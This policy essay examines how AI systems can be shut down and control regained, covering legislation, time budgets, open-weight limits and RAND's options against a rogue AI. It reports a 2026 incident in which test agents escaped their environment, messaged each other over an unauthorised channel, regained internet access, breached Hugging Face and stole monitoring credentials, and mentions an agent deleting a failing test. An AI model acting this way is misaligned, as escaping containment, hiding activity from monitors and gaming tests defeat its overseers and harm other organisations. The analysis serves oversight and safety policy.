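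Some corrections have to be automatic, because a filter that waited for a person's approval might act only after instructions for making a pathogen had reached the user. Other corrections need human judgement, and the paper combines the two in a scenario where a model's answers stop matching the questions. Once customers have marked more than 3 percent of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. The security team on duty then finds evidence of a hack. Because the written plan allows it, the team's leader orders a full shutdown at five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep. The paper compares this shared authority to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production.

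Thresholds can also be too sensitive. Staff who get false alarms every night start to ignore them, and an automatic system may withdraw a model for no good reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

A developer that has promised customers a minimum amount of running time may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, so the paper recommends that contracts include exceptions for emergencies and that developers decide early how to handle refunds. It also recommends that contracts require a fallback for safety-critical uses. The fallback could be approved access during a restriction, an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. The paper acknowledges that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be wiser than relying on a fallback.

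This is a plan based on hypothetical scenarios. The authors expected companies to have some of these tools already, but knew of no evidence that the tools would be enough in a catastrophe. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the plan and adds little evidence, though it stresses that the measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring.

The paper's best argument for a legal duty is that a company that withdraws its model out of caution may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that binds both reduces that disadvantage. H.R. 9917 adopts most of the range of measures but little of the preparation. It does not require a response plan, trained staff or suitable contracts, so a company could have every measure the bill lists in place and still hesitate to use one.

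### What the developer's switch cannot reach

A developer loses control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the model was available through Moonshot's API and that the company had promised the weights by 4 November. Until Moonshot published them on 4 November, it could have withdrawn the model from the public by closing its own service. Closing the service now would stop only the copies that Moonshot runs.

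A developer whose weights are stolen is in much the same position, though not by choice, and the damage can spread to other companies. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, one company's model leaks, and people use it to defeat the safeguards on a competitor's more capable model. The competitor can't recall the leaked model, so it takes its own model offline, cutting off its customers, while it builds better defences.

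Switching off a model also does not stop work it has already handed on. Suppose an agent writes a program that deletes old records and schedules it to run every night on a customer's server. If the developer stops all inference one afternoon, the program still runs that night because it no longer needs the model. Likewise, the shutdown does not cancel a payment that a bank has accepted or an order that a supplier has dispatched. The customer has to find and cancel each of these tasks, which is much easier with a log of what the agent did.

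### A lead of about three months

How much open weights limit a shutdown duty depends partly on how good the open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each leading open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

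On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private, possibly because developers can prepare for public questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have had better models privately before releasing them, which would make the true gap longer than 93 days.

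Even so, closed models' lead of a few months over open-weight models limits what a duty on developers alone can achieve. Suppose the government orders a company to withdraw a closed model because it is too good at finding flaws in software. If an open-weight model matches it three months after the closed model's release, an order in the second week gains about eleven weeks, and an order in the fourth month may gain nothing. General scores are only a rough guide to the length of the lead, since a model can match another overall and be much worse at the dangerous task. The open-weight model may also come from a country where the order has no force.

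A shutdown is more useful when the problem is a fault specific to one model, such as pursuing goals nobody gave it, because a rival with the same benchmark score may not have that fault. A shutdown duty on developers therefore suits such faults better than dangerous abilities that other companies will soon reproduce. For those abilities, a shutdown mainly delays the danger, and its value depends on whether people use the delay to repair vulnerable systems. This strengthens the case for placing duties on deployers and data-centre operators too.

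### Microsoft's layered safeguards

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, recommends that every AI agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits, monitor important actions and keep records that others could verify. "High-consequence" systems would also need a tested, externally controlled safety brake that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity.

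Giving each AI agent its own login would make it easier to shut down one agent, because its owner could cancel that login and leave the model available to everyone else. When twenty agents share an employee's login, cancelling it to stop one agent also locks out the other nineteen and the employee. Cancelling an agent's login would not undo work that other systems had already accepted, but records of the agent's activity under that login would help people find the work.

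Microsoft insists on outside controls because of how it understands the danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the policy for its own models, defines loss of control as a state in which a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". A brake that relied on the model's cooperation would be useless in that state. Microsoft's 2023 proposal reserved the brake for systems that ran infrastructure, whereas the new one would apply wherever the consequences are serious enough. The paper's executive summary does not specify who would operate the brake. Microsoft also sells identity and security software, so it would profit from some of the rules it recommends, although that doesn't make them wrong.

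Microsoft also wants cloud companies and other providers to identify customers who obtain frontier-scale computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities, as well as whoever ultimately controls that access. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists this among the company's five main proposals to federal lawmakers. These checks would help a developer block the right account and help a cloud company find out who was running a downloaded model on its machines.

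The plan would also let the US government halt the release of a frontier model it considered too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). Stopping a model before release disrupts users least, because nobody depends on it yet. Brad Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. He would also bar private companies from building AI applications to break encryption and from letting AI develop ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

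Mandatory government testing would cover only the most advanced models, and Constantin reports that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. But testing before release is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Microsoft proposes to respond to the spread of such capabilities by using the interval after a breakthrough to strengthen the systems that people could attack with them. Based on Raschka's figures, that interval may be about three months.

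### Switches in the chips

Some proposals would build controls into the chips that run AI. The more modest ones would let a chip confirm its location, so that a government could detect smuggling, but this would not shut down a model by itself. A stronger design would make the chip work only while it held a valid licence, which would have to be renewed at intervals. If the licence lapsed, the chip would stop, regardless of who had trained the model or owned the copy. This would stop even an open-weight model on a private server, which its developer cannot switch off.

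Chips already in use may lack the licensing feature, and replacing them would take years. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, which the scheme might not cover. Dangerous and harmless models are also hard to distinguish at the chip level because both consist of the same kinds of arithmetic. A fault in the licensing system could therefore stop a hospital's computers along with the intended target. The keys for issuing licences would need very strong protection. H.R. 9917 would not require any such feature.

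### Global options against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, examines what options might remain if all these switches failed. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against a hypothetical AI that is out of human control, has spread or is likely to spread across the world's computers, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

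The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on data centres is very uncertain because buildings give some protection. For example, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. Damage to power supplies would be massive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

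Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no single organisation controls it. The government could try to take over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. That system's 13 root servers are run by 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. However, stored copies of the address records would keep most of the internet working for about a day. Stopping the largest networks from directing traffic would require control of companies in many countries. Vermeer finds that physically disconnecting everything is not feasible, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and it would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of infrastructure.

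The remaining option is to release other software that uses up the computing power the AI needs, or that finds and deletes the AI's copies. This would probably do less collateral damage, but it is also the most speculative option, and the new software might itself get out of control.

Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his findings don't count against them. Where the authorities know which machines to stop, he thinks a local power cut would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. He also recommends that governments agree on plans with other countries and companies before a crisis, since coordinated local and national responses could work faster and do less harm than one country acting alone.

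## How quickly people must regain control

An operator may need only a second to disconnect an AI system from a power grid, but 15 minutes to start running the grid without it. A lawmaker who sets a deadline has to decide whether it covers the disconnection or the return to human control. None of the American shutdown texts gives a figure for either. The Montana provision now in force, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, requires only a risk-management policy, so it needs no deadline.

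### "Reasonable", "promptly" and "as soon as practicable"

| Wording | Text and status | What must happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| "Within a reasonable amount of time" | Montana's SB 212 as introduced; clause dropped in 2025 | Deployer disables the AI's control and people take over |
| "Promptly" | California's SB 1047; vetoed in 2024 | Developer carries out a full shutdown |
| "As soon as practicable" | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917; in a House committee | Company that has received an emergency order preserves the weights, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed |

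Only the clause in the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* set a time limit for the whole process, including the return to human control. It would have left the courts to decide what counted as a "reasonable" time, which they usually do by looking at the circumstances. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most states' law on business dealings, ties a reasonable time to the "nature, purpose, and circumstances" of the action.

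In negligence cases, courts may also weigh the cost of a precaution against the danger. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a utility has a 1 percent chance each year of an AI fault that would cause a $50 million blackout, and an extra night operator could prevent the blackout. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the operator costs $150,000 a year, a court that followed Hand would expect the utility to hire the operator. The utility could not defend a slow handover merely by showing that its neighbours were just as slow. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

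The California Legislature chose the word "promptly" for SB 1047, which sounds stricter but also sets no exact time limit. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge must promptly review the grounds for an arrest made without a warrant. Lower courts disagreed about what this meant for 16 years, until the Supreme Court set a general limit of 48 hours in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* in 1991.

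What counts as "as soon as practicable" depends partly on what the company can manage. A company whose systems take a day to stop could argue that a day was practicable, and a regulator would have to show that the company should have prepared better. In the AI Kill Switch Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, the phrase applies to preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming compliance, but not directly to the shutdown. A company can't confirm a shutdown it hasn't carried out, so the bill implies some urgency, and the government could presumably write a deadline into an order. The bill itself sets no exact time limit for stopping the system, though it requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

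Regulators often add figures to words like these. The EU's data-protection law requires organisations to report a breach of personal data "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the grid, has operating limits that protect against blackouts spreading from one region to another. Each of these limits has its own maximum time for correcting a violation, which may not exceed 30 minutes.

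NERC's approach suits AI better than a single deadline would, because the time available to regain control varies so much. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, whereas a reservoir may take days to overflow. A law could require each deployer to calculate how long it has, as chemical engineers already do, and to show that its staff can act within that time.

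### The time budget

The chemical industry calls the available time "process safety time". Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in chemical and similar plants, it runs from a failure in the process or its controls, even one nobody notices, to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. If a reactor loses its cooling at noon and would burst at 12:08, the process safety time is eight minutes. The sensor, controller and emergency valve must together finish responding in less than that. Many engineers aim for half the process safety time, since sensors can be slow and valves can stick.

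An AI system that people must take over from has a longer chain of steps:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to disable + time to take over < time until harm*

Imagine an AI system that balances a regional grid and starts sending power stations the wrong instructions. If nobody intervenes, overloaded lines will cause a blackout after 20 minutes.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes since the fault |
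|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 6 | 6 |
| Decide to disconnect the AI | 5 | 11 |
| Disable its control | 1 | 12 |
| Operators take over | 10 | 22 |

The utility's switch is fast and works, but the utility still has a blackout because its operators gain control two minutes too late. A faster switch would not solve the problem, since the total time would be 21 minutes even if disconnection were instant.

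The utility would do better to shorten the other steps or let them overlap. The operators could be in control by about minute 16 if they started preparing when the alarm sounded at minute 6 and could do everything except the final switchover while a supervisor decided. The utility could also let the shift operator disconnect the AI without asking a supervisor, which might save most of the five minutes the decision takes. Better monitoring could cut detection time from six minutes to three, although a more sensitive alarm would go off more often when nothing was wrong.

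An average total below the limit isn't enough, because each step takes longer on some days than on others. Suppose the utility cuts its average total to 18 minutes, with standard deviations (a measure of how much the times vary) of 3 minutes for detection, 3 for the decision, half a minute for disconnection and 4 for the takeover. If the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(3² + 3² + 0.5² + 4²), or about 5.9 minutes. If the total is also normally distributed, the utility would miss the 20-minute limit in about 37 percent of cases. It should therefore plan around its slow responses, such as those at four in the morning on a holiday.

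Engineers in other industries are cautious about how fast people can respond. In chemical plants, a common rule of thumb is not to count on an operator's response to an alarm unless the operator has at least ten minutes. Nuclear designers in several countries assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to handle it until then. By the nuclear standard, the utility shouldn't count on its operators within 20 minutes and would need an automatic fallback.

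### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give most of the dates needed to compare the incident with a time budget.

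| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents through a channel OpenAI had not authorised |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 9–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face |
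| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Another alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved |

The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face's own investigation, as Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

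The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to prevent the break-in. The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July, about eleven days after the agents regained access, and OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. About 98 percent of the delay therefore came before the alert. Even if OpenAI had stopped the runs as soon as the alert came, it would have been eight days too late to prevent the break-in.

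By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI had played no part in ending it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it credited its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack, as Forlini noted in a later article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

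The calculation is quite different if it starts from the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face's servers were not harmed until two weeks later, so a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have left plenty of time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The monitoring tool had detected the activity, but the on-call staff wrongly decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

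Some of this is hindsight, as OpenAI acknowledges when it writes that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An alert about odd behaviour in a hacking test does not predict a break-in at another company. An internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May and had seen agents gain forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. A time budget must therefore count a danger as detected only when somebody with authority to act understands it.

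OpenAI also had a chance to regain control on 5 July. Its security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the damaged service, which happened to erase the message board. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet and rebuilt the board. An interruption like this achieves little if the operators restart the system before they understand why it misbehaved.

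The response on 19 July was too slow to prevent a different harm. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents inside OpenAI's network used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI's responders began to stop the runs almost three hours later. Even if detection accounts for most of a delay, serious harm can occur in the remaining hours.

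Stopping everything took much longer than stopping the first runs. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model's family by 23 July, and it halted all training and inference of the main model two days later. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which few people had been using. A record of where every copy runs, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend, would have been useful.

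### When the clock should start

Governor Gavin Newsom had more than this incident in mind when he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. The order refers to AI agents that worked, "in some instances undetected for months", to hack other companies, without naming any companies. OpenAI's timeline fits the phrase only loosely, since agents began misusing its systems in May but attacked Hugging Face for five days. The phrase is weak evidence about how long detection usually takes, because it comes from the governor's reasons for acting rather than from the findings of an investigation.

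The order is in force, but it does not require any developer to have a "kill switch". Newsom asked a state agency to advise him by 16 November on possible changes to the law, including such a switch for frontier models. An independent verification organization would continually check the switch's effectiveness. A check that covered only the switch would have found little wrong with one that could stop every agent in a minute, even though that speed would have made almost no difference if the agents had already worked unnoticed for two months.

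Hugging Face, by contrast, was alerted early but responded slowly. Its first alerts came on 11 July, the day the agents began running code on its servers, according to 鲍 in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese news report on an article by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and the company needed two days to remove them. This happened at a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the company's improvements that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The alert at OpenAI also came at a weekend, on Sunday 19 July.

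Detection is likely to take longest when an AI system works out of sight without stopping a service or tripping an alarm. A failure that causes a blackout is easy to detect, but the handover to people may then take longest. A legal deadline should suit both cases, so it matters a great deal when its clock starts. If it starts when a company becomes aware of a problem, as the reporting deadline in H.R. 9917 does, a company with poor monitoring has more time than one with good monitoring. The bill does not require companies to monitor their systems. If the clock starts when the fault occurs, companies have a reason to invest in detection, but a regulator may be able to establish the starting time only afterwards, from the company's logs.

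### How operators lose the skill to take over

The last step in the budget assumes that the operators can do the AI's job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this becomes less likely the better the automation works. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But people learn to control a plant by controlling it, so an experienced operator who has only watched a screen for years may have lost the skill. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong.

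Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch well enough to notice the fault. Research on attention had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but a controller that compensates for a growing fault may hide it until it is too large to correct. The grid AI might make up for a failing power station in this way until it ran out of spare capacity.

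Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The ten minutes in the grid example therefore seem optimistic for someone who has not been following the process closely.

She argued from studies of process plants and aircraft and did not measure how quickly skill fades. Modern displays may help, but the basic mechanism still applies to AI. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to practise.

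### What drivers can do in ten seconds

The best measurements of how quickly people regain control come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, mostly in driving simulators, in which an automated car handed control back to its driver. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker in urgent situations, when the warning included a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. Response times also tended to vary more between drivers when the average was longer.

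People take longer to regain control than to respond. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation handed over. A regulator who measured only the time until a driver touched the wheel would greatly underestimate how long it took to regain control.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 in many countries that apply UN vehicle rules, does not rely on the driver taking back control in time. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 kilometres an hour and, since amendments in 2023, up to 130. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It makes the warning more insistent after no more than four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car may begin a "minimum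 risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds before doing so, except after a severe failure. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average response in Zhang and colleagues' studies, but shorter than the slowest responses and the time Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily. The regulation is sensible because it combines the transition period with a fallback for drivers who don't respond. It also keeps the automation running until the driver is ready, which is the reverse of how most people picture a kill switch. The grid operators could use the same sequence when the AI is still working properly and only needs to hand over control, for instance because a storm is about to exceed its limits.

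Leaving the AI running until its replacement is ready does not work if the AI itself is the danger, for example if an agent is breaking into another company. The deployer then needs a simpler system that can take control immediately and keep operations stable until people are ready to take over. Drivers also have an advantage over grid operators, because most of them regularly drive by hand and can see the road ahead.

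### Ukraine's grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also sabotaged the equipment that the companies used to control the substations remotely, so crews had to drive there and close the breakers by hand. The companies restored power within about six hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016), a report for the American electricity industry, describes the attack.

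No AI was involved, but the operators had lost control of their computers to somebody else, which is the problem that a return to human control is meant to solve. They recovered quickly because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. Specialists warned afterwards that some American utilities, which rely more on automation, might take longer to recover from a similar attack.

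The recovery came too late to prevent the blackout, though, because customers lost power within minutes. The crews only shortened it. Six hours without electricity in December is tolerable for most households but may not be for someone on a home ventilator. The companies also had to run their networks with reduced automation for months while they repaired the damage, so a fallback may have to last far longer than the emergency.

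### Why stopping may not be safe

The reactors at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically, as designed, when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. Nuclear fuel still produces about 6 percent of its full-power heat just after the chain reaction stops, and it needs cooling for a long time afterwards. The tsunami that followed the earthquake knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted even though the shutdown had worked.

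A safe state requires more than stopping the system. The designer has to make sure that the system can reach that state from whatever it is doing, and that the parts needed to maintain it keep working when the AI stops. Engineers often build the safe state into the hardware. For example, a spring may close a fuel valve when the power fails, while another opens a cooling valve. A valve that moves to the wrong position can cause an accident during an otherwise harmless shutdown.

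Software needs to be designed so that people can stop it safely at any moment. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is moving patient records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old database before writing it to the new one. Stopping the agent between those two steps could leave a patient's record in neither database. A better design would write the new copy, check it and only then delete the old one, so that a stop at any point leaves at least one complete record. The designer has to build this in beforehand, because the person who presses the switch may have no time to find out what the agent is doing.

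Some safe states are temporary. If the grid AI stops, each power station could hold the output it was last told to produce, while simple automatic controls make small corrections. That might be safe for half an hour at night, but not at six in the evening when people come home and turn on their ovens. Holding the output also wouldn't help if the last instruction was faulty, in which case the stations should return to an earlier schedule that people have checked. If a hold gave people ten more minutes to take over, on top of the 20 in the grid example, the utility would have enough time for its 22-minute response.

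For some systems, any gap in control is unsafe. An AI that adjusts a patient's ventilator has to hand over immediately to a simpler controller or to a nurse, because the patient can't wait while people decide what to do.

### What a fallback costs

People are the most expensive part of a manual fallback. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, illness and training raise that to about five or six. If running the grid by hand takes two people at a time, the utility needs ten to twelve, and it may have bought the AI partly to avoid paying them. Keeping staff on call at home would cost less, but their travel time to the control room would count against the 20 minutes.

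Those people also need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that was impractical. If each of eleven operators spent one eight-hour day a month on a simulator, the utility would pay for 1,056 hours a year, about half of a full-time job. Practice on the real grid needs less extra staff time. However, the utility gives up some of the AI's savings while people run the grid, and people make mistakes. Drills to test whether the arrangement works would take further time.

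Equipment is the remaining expense. Manual controls need maintenance even if nobody uses them for years, and crews need diagrams and radios that don't depend on the failed network. Utilities often lend one another crews after storms, which makes preparing for a rare emergency cheaper. That arrangement may not help if a developer shuts down a model that many utilities use.

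## Who may order a shutdown

A law that requires a shutdown switch does not by itself let anyone other than the developer order its use, and the developer may not want to use it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, left the decision to the developer, although the state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order to slow, suspend or shut down a particular AI system. California's governor now wants a similar power for his state.

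Neither the shutdown power in H.R. 9917 nor the one proposed in California existed in early December 2026. The bill was still in a House committee, and California's proposal was only a recommendation. But a US Commerce Department order under existing export-control law had already taken two frontier models offline in June. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing that power.

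### An emergency order under H.R. 9917

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend government networks and infrastructure against hackers. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an order would go through these steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and find that a "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary | None |
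| Order a proportionate response | Secretary | None |
| Preserve the weights and operating records, notify operators and users, confirm compliance | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
| Verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means | Secretary | None |
| Report to Congress | Secretary | None |
| Petition for reconsideration, while the order stays in force | Company | 48 hours after the order |
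| Decide the petition; silence counts as refusal | Secretary | Five days after the petition |
| Ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for review | Company | 60 days after the order |

The Secretary must consult the other two officials but does not need their agreement. The Secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, not on a forecast that a model will soon become dangerous. But some covered incidents, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, involve no damage, so an order could still prevent harm.

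The response must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could order the company to suspend a single account, stop inference or shut the system down. The proportionality requirement does not mention the damage that the order itself might do. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule on shutdown capability, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders.

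If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to petition. If it uses all that time, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer. The model could be offline for a week before the company gets a reply, from the same official who issued the order. The company could go to court sooner, because the bill does not require it to petition first. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power.

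An order has no expiry date. If the Secretary never lifts it, the company has to win in court or keep the system off. Under the bill, only the company may petition or seek review. A hospital that lost its triage tool would receive notice "to the extent practicable" but could not appeal under these provisions.

### Penalties and an exception for defects

A company that broke the general rules, for instance by having no shutdown capability, would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must weigh factors such as the company's good faith and its past violations.

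The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum penalty would exceed its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day. The higher penalty would cost it about 15 percent of that, so it might be able to afford to defy an order for a few days. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to make the company comply.

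One exception in the bill could weaken the penalties considerably. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault in a reporting system, but the exception also applies to emergency orders. A company that received an order and then discovered that its switch did not work could argue that it owed no penalty if it repaired the switch within 30 days.

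### What counts as a covered incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
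- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are fairly clear, but they apply only after the harm has happened. Loss of control can apply earlier, but it is less clearly defined. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' press release, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Rozen's Reuters article, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), summarises the scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The definition itself requires neither catastrophe nor risk. Its examples are serious, such as a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but they do not limit the definition.

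If a programmer asks an AI agent to repair some software and the agent deletes the test that the software keeps failing, the agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Shutting down the model over this would be disproportionate, and no sensible Secretary would order it. Still, the company might have to report the incident, and a Secretary who wanted to act against the company could use it as a reason.

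It is also unclear whether misuse counts as loss of control. A model that helps a criminal may be doing what its user asked, which is not loss of control in the ordinary sense. But the bill distinguishes users from operators, and the developer presumably did not intend the crime, so a literal reading could include misuse.

### The exclusion for testing

None of these events is a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In these tests, developers try to get their models to lie or resist shutdown. If every bad result could lead to a government order, developers would have a reason to test less.

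Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the breach of Hugging Face "occurred during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the breach, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" and a test might remain structured even after the agents escaped.

The government could answer that courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific one before it, so the exclusion covers other testing only if, like red-teaming, it takes place in a controlled environment. This is the more sensible interpretation, since otherwise a developer could avoid an emergency order by calling a dangerous run an evaluation. But the wording leaves enough doubt for a company to contest the order in court.

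The dates help explain the mismatch. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the breach. The breach may have hastened the bill's introduction, but the drafters probably did not have it in mind when they wrote the exclusion. The wording was still in the bill when Broadband Breakfast quoted it in November, after the breach had become public.

Even on the government's reading, the bill might have covered only part of the attacker, which Roll Call describes as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. If the GPT model was already on sale, the Secretary might have been able to restrict it but not the unreleased model.

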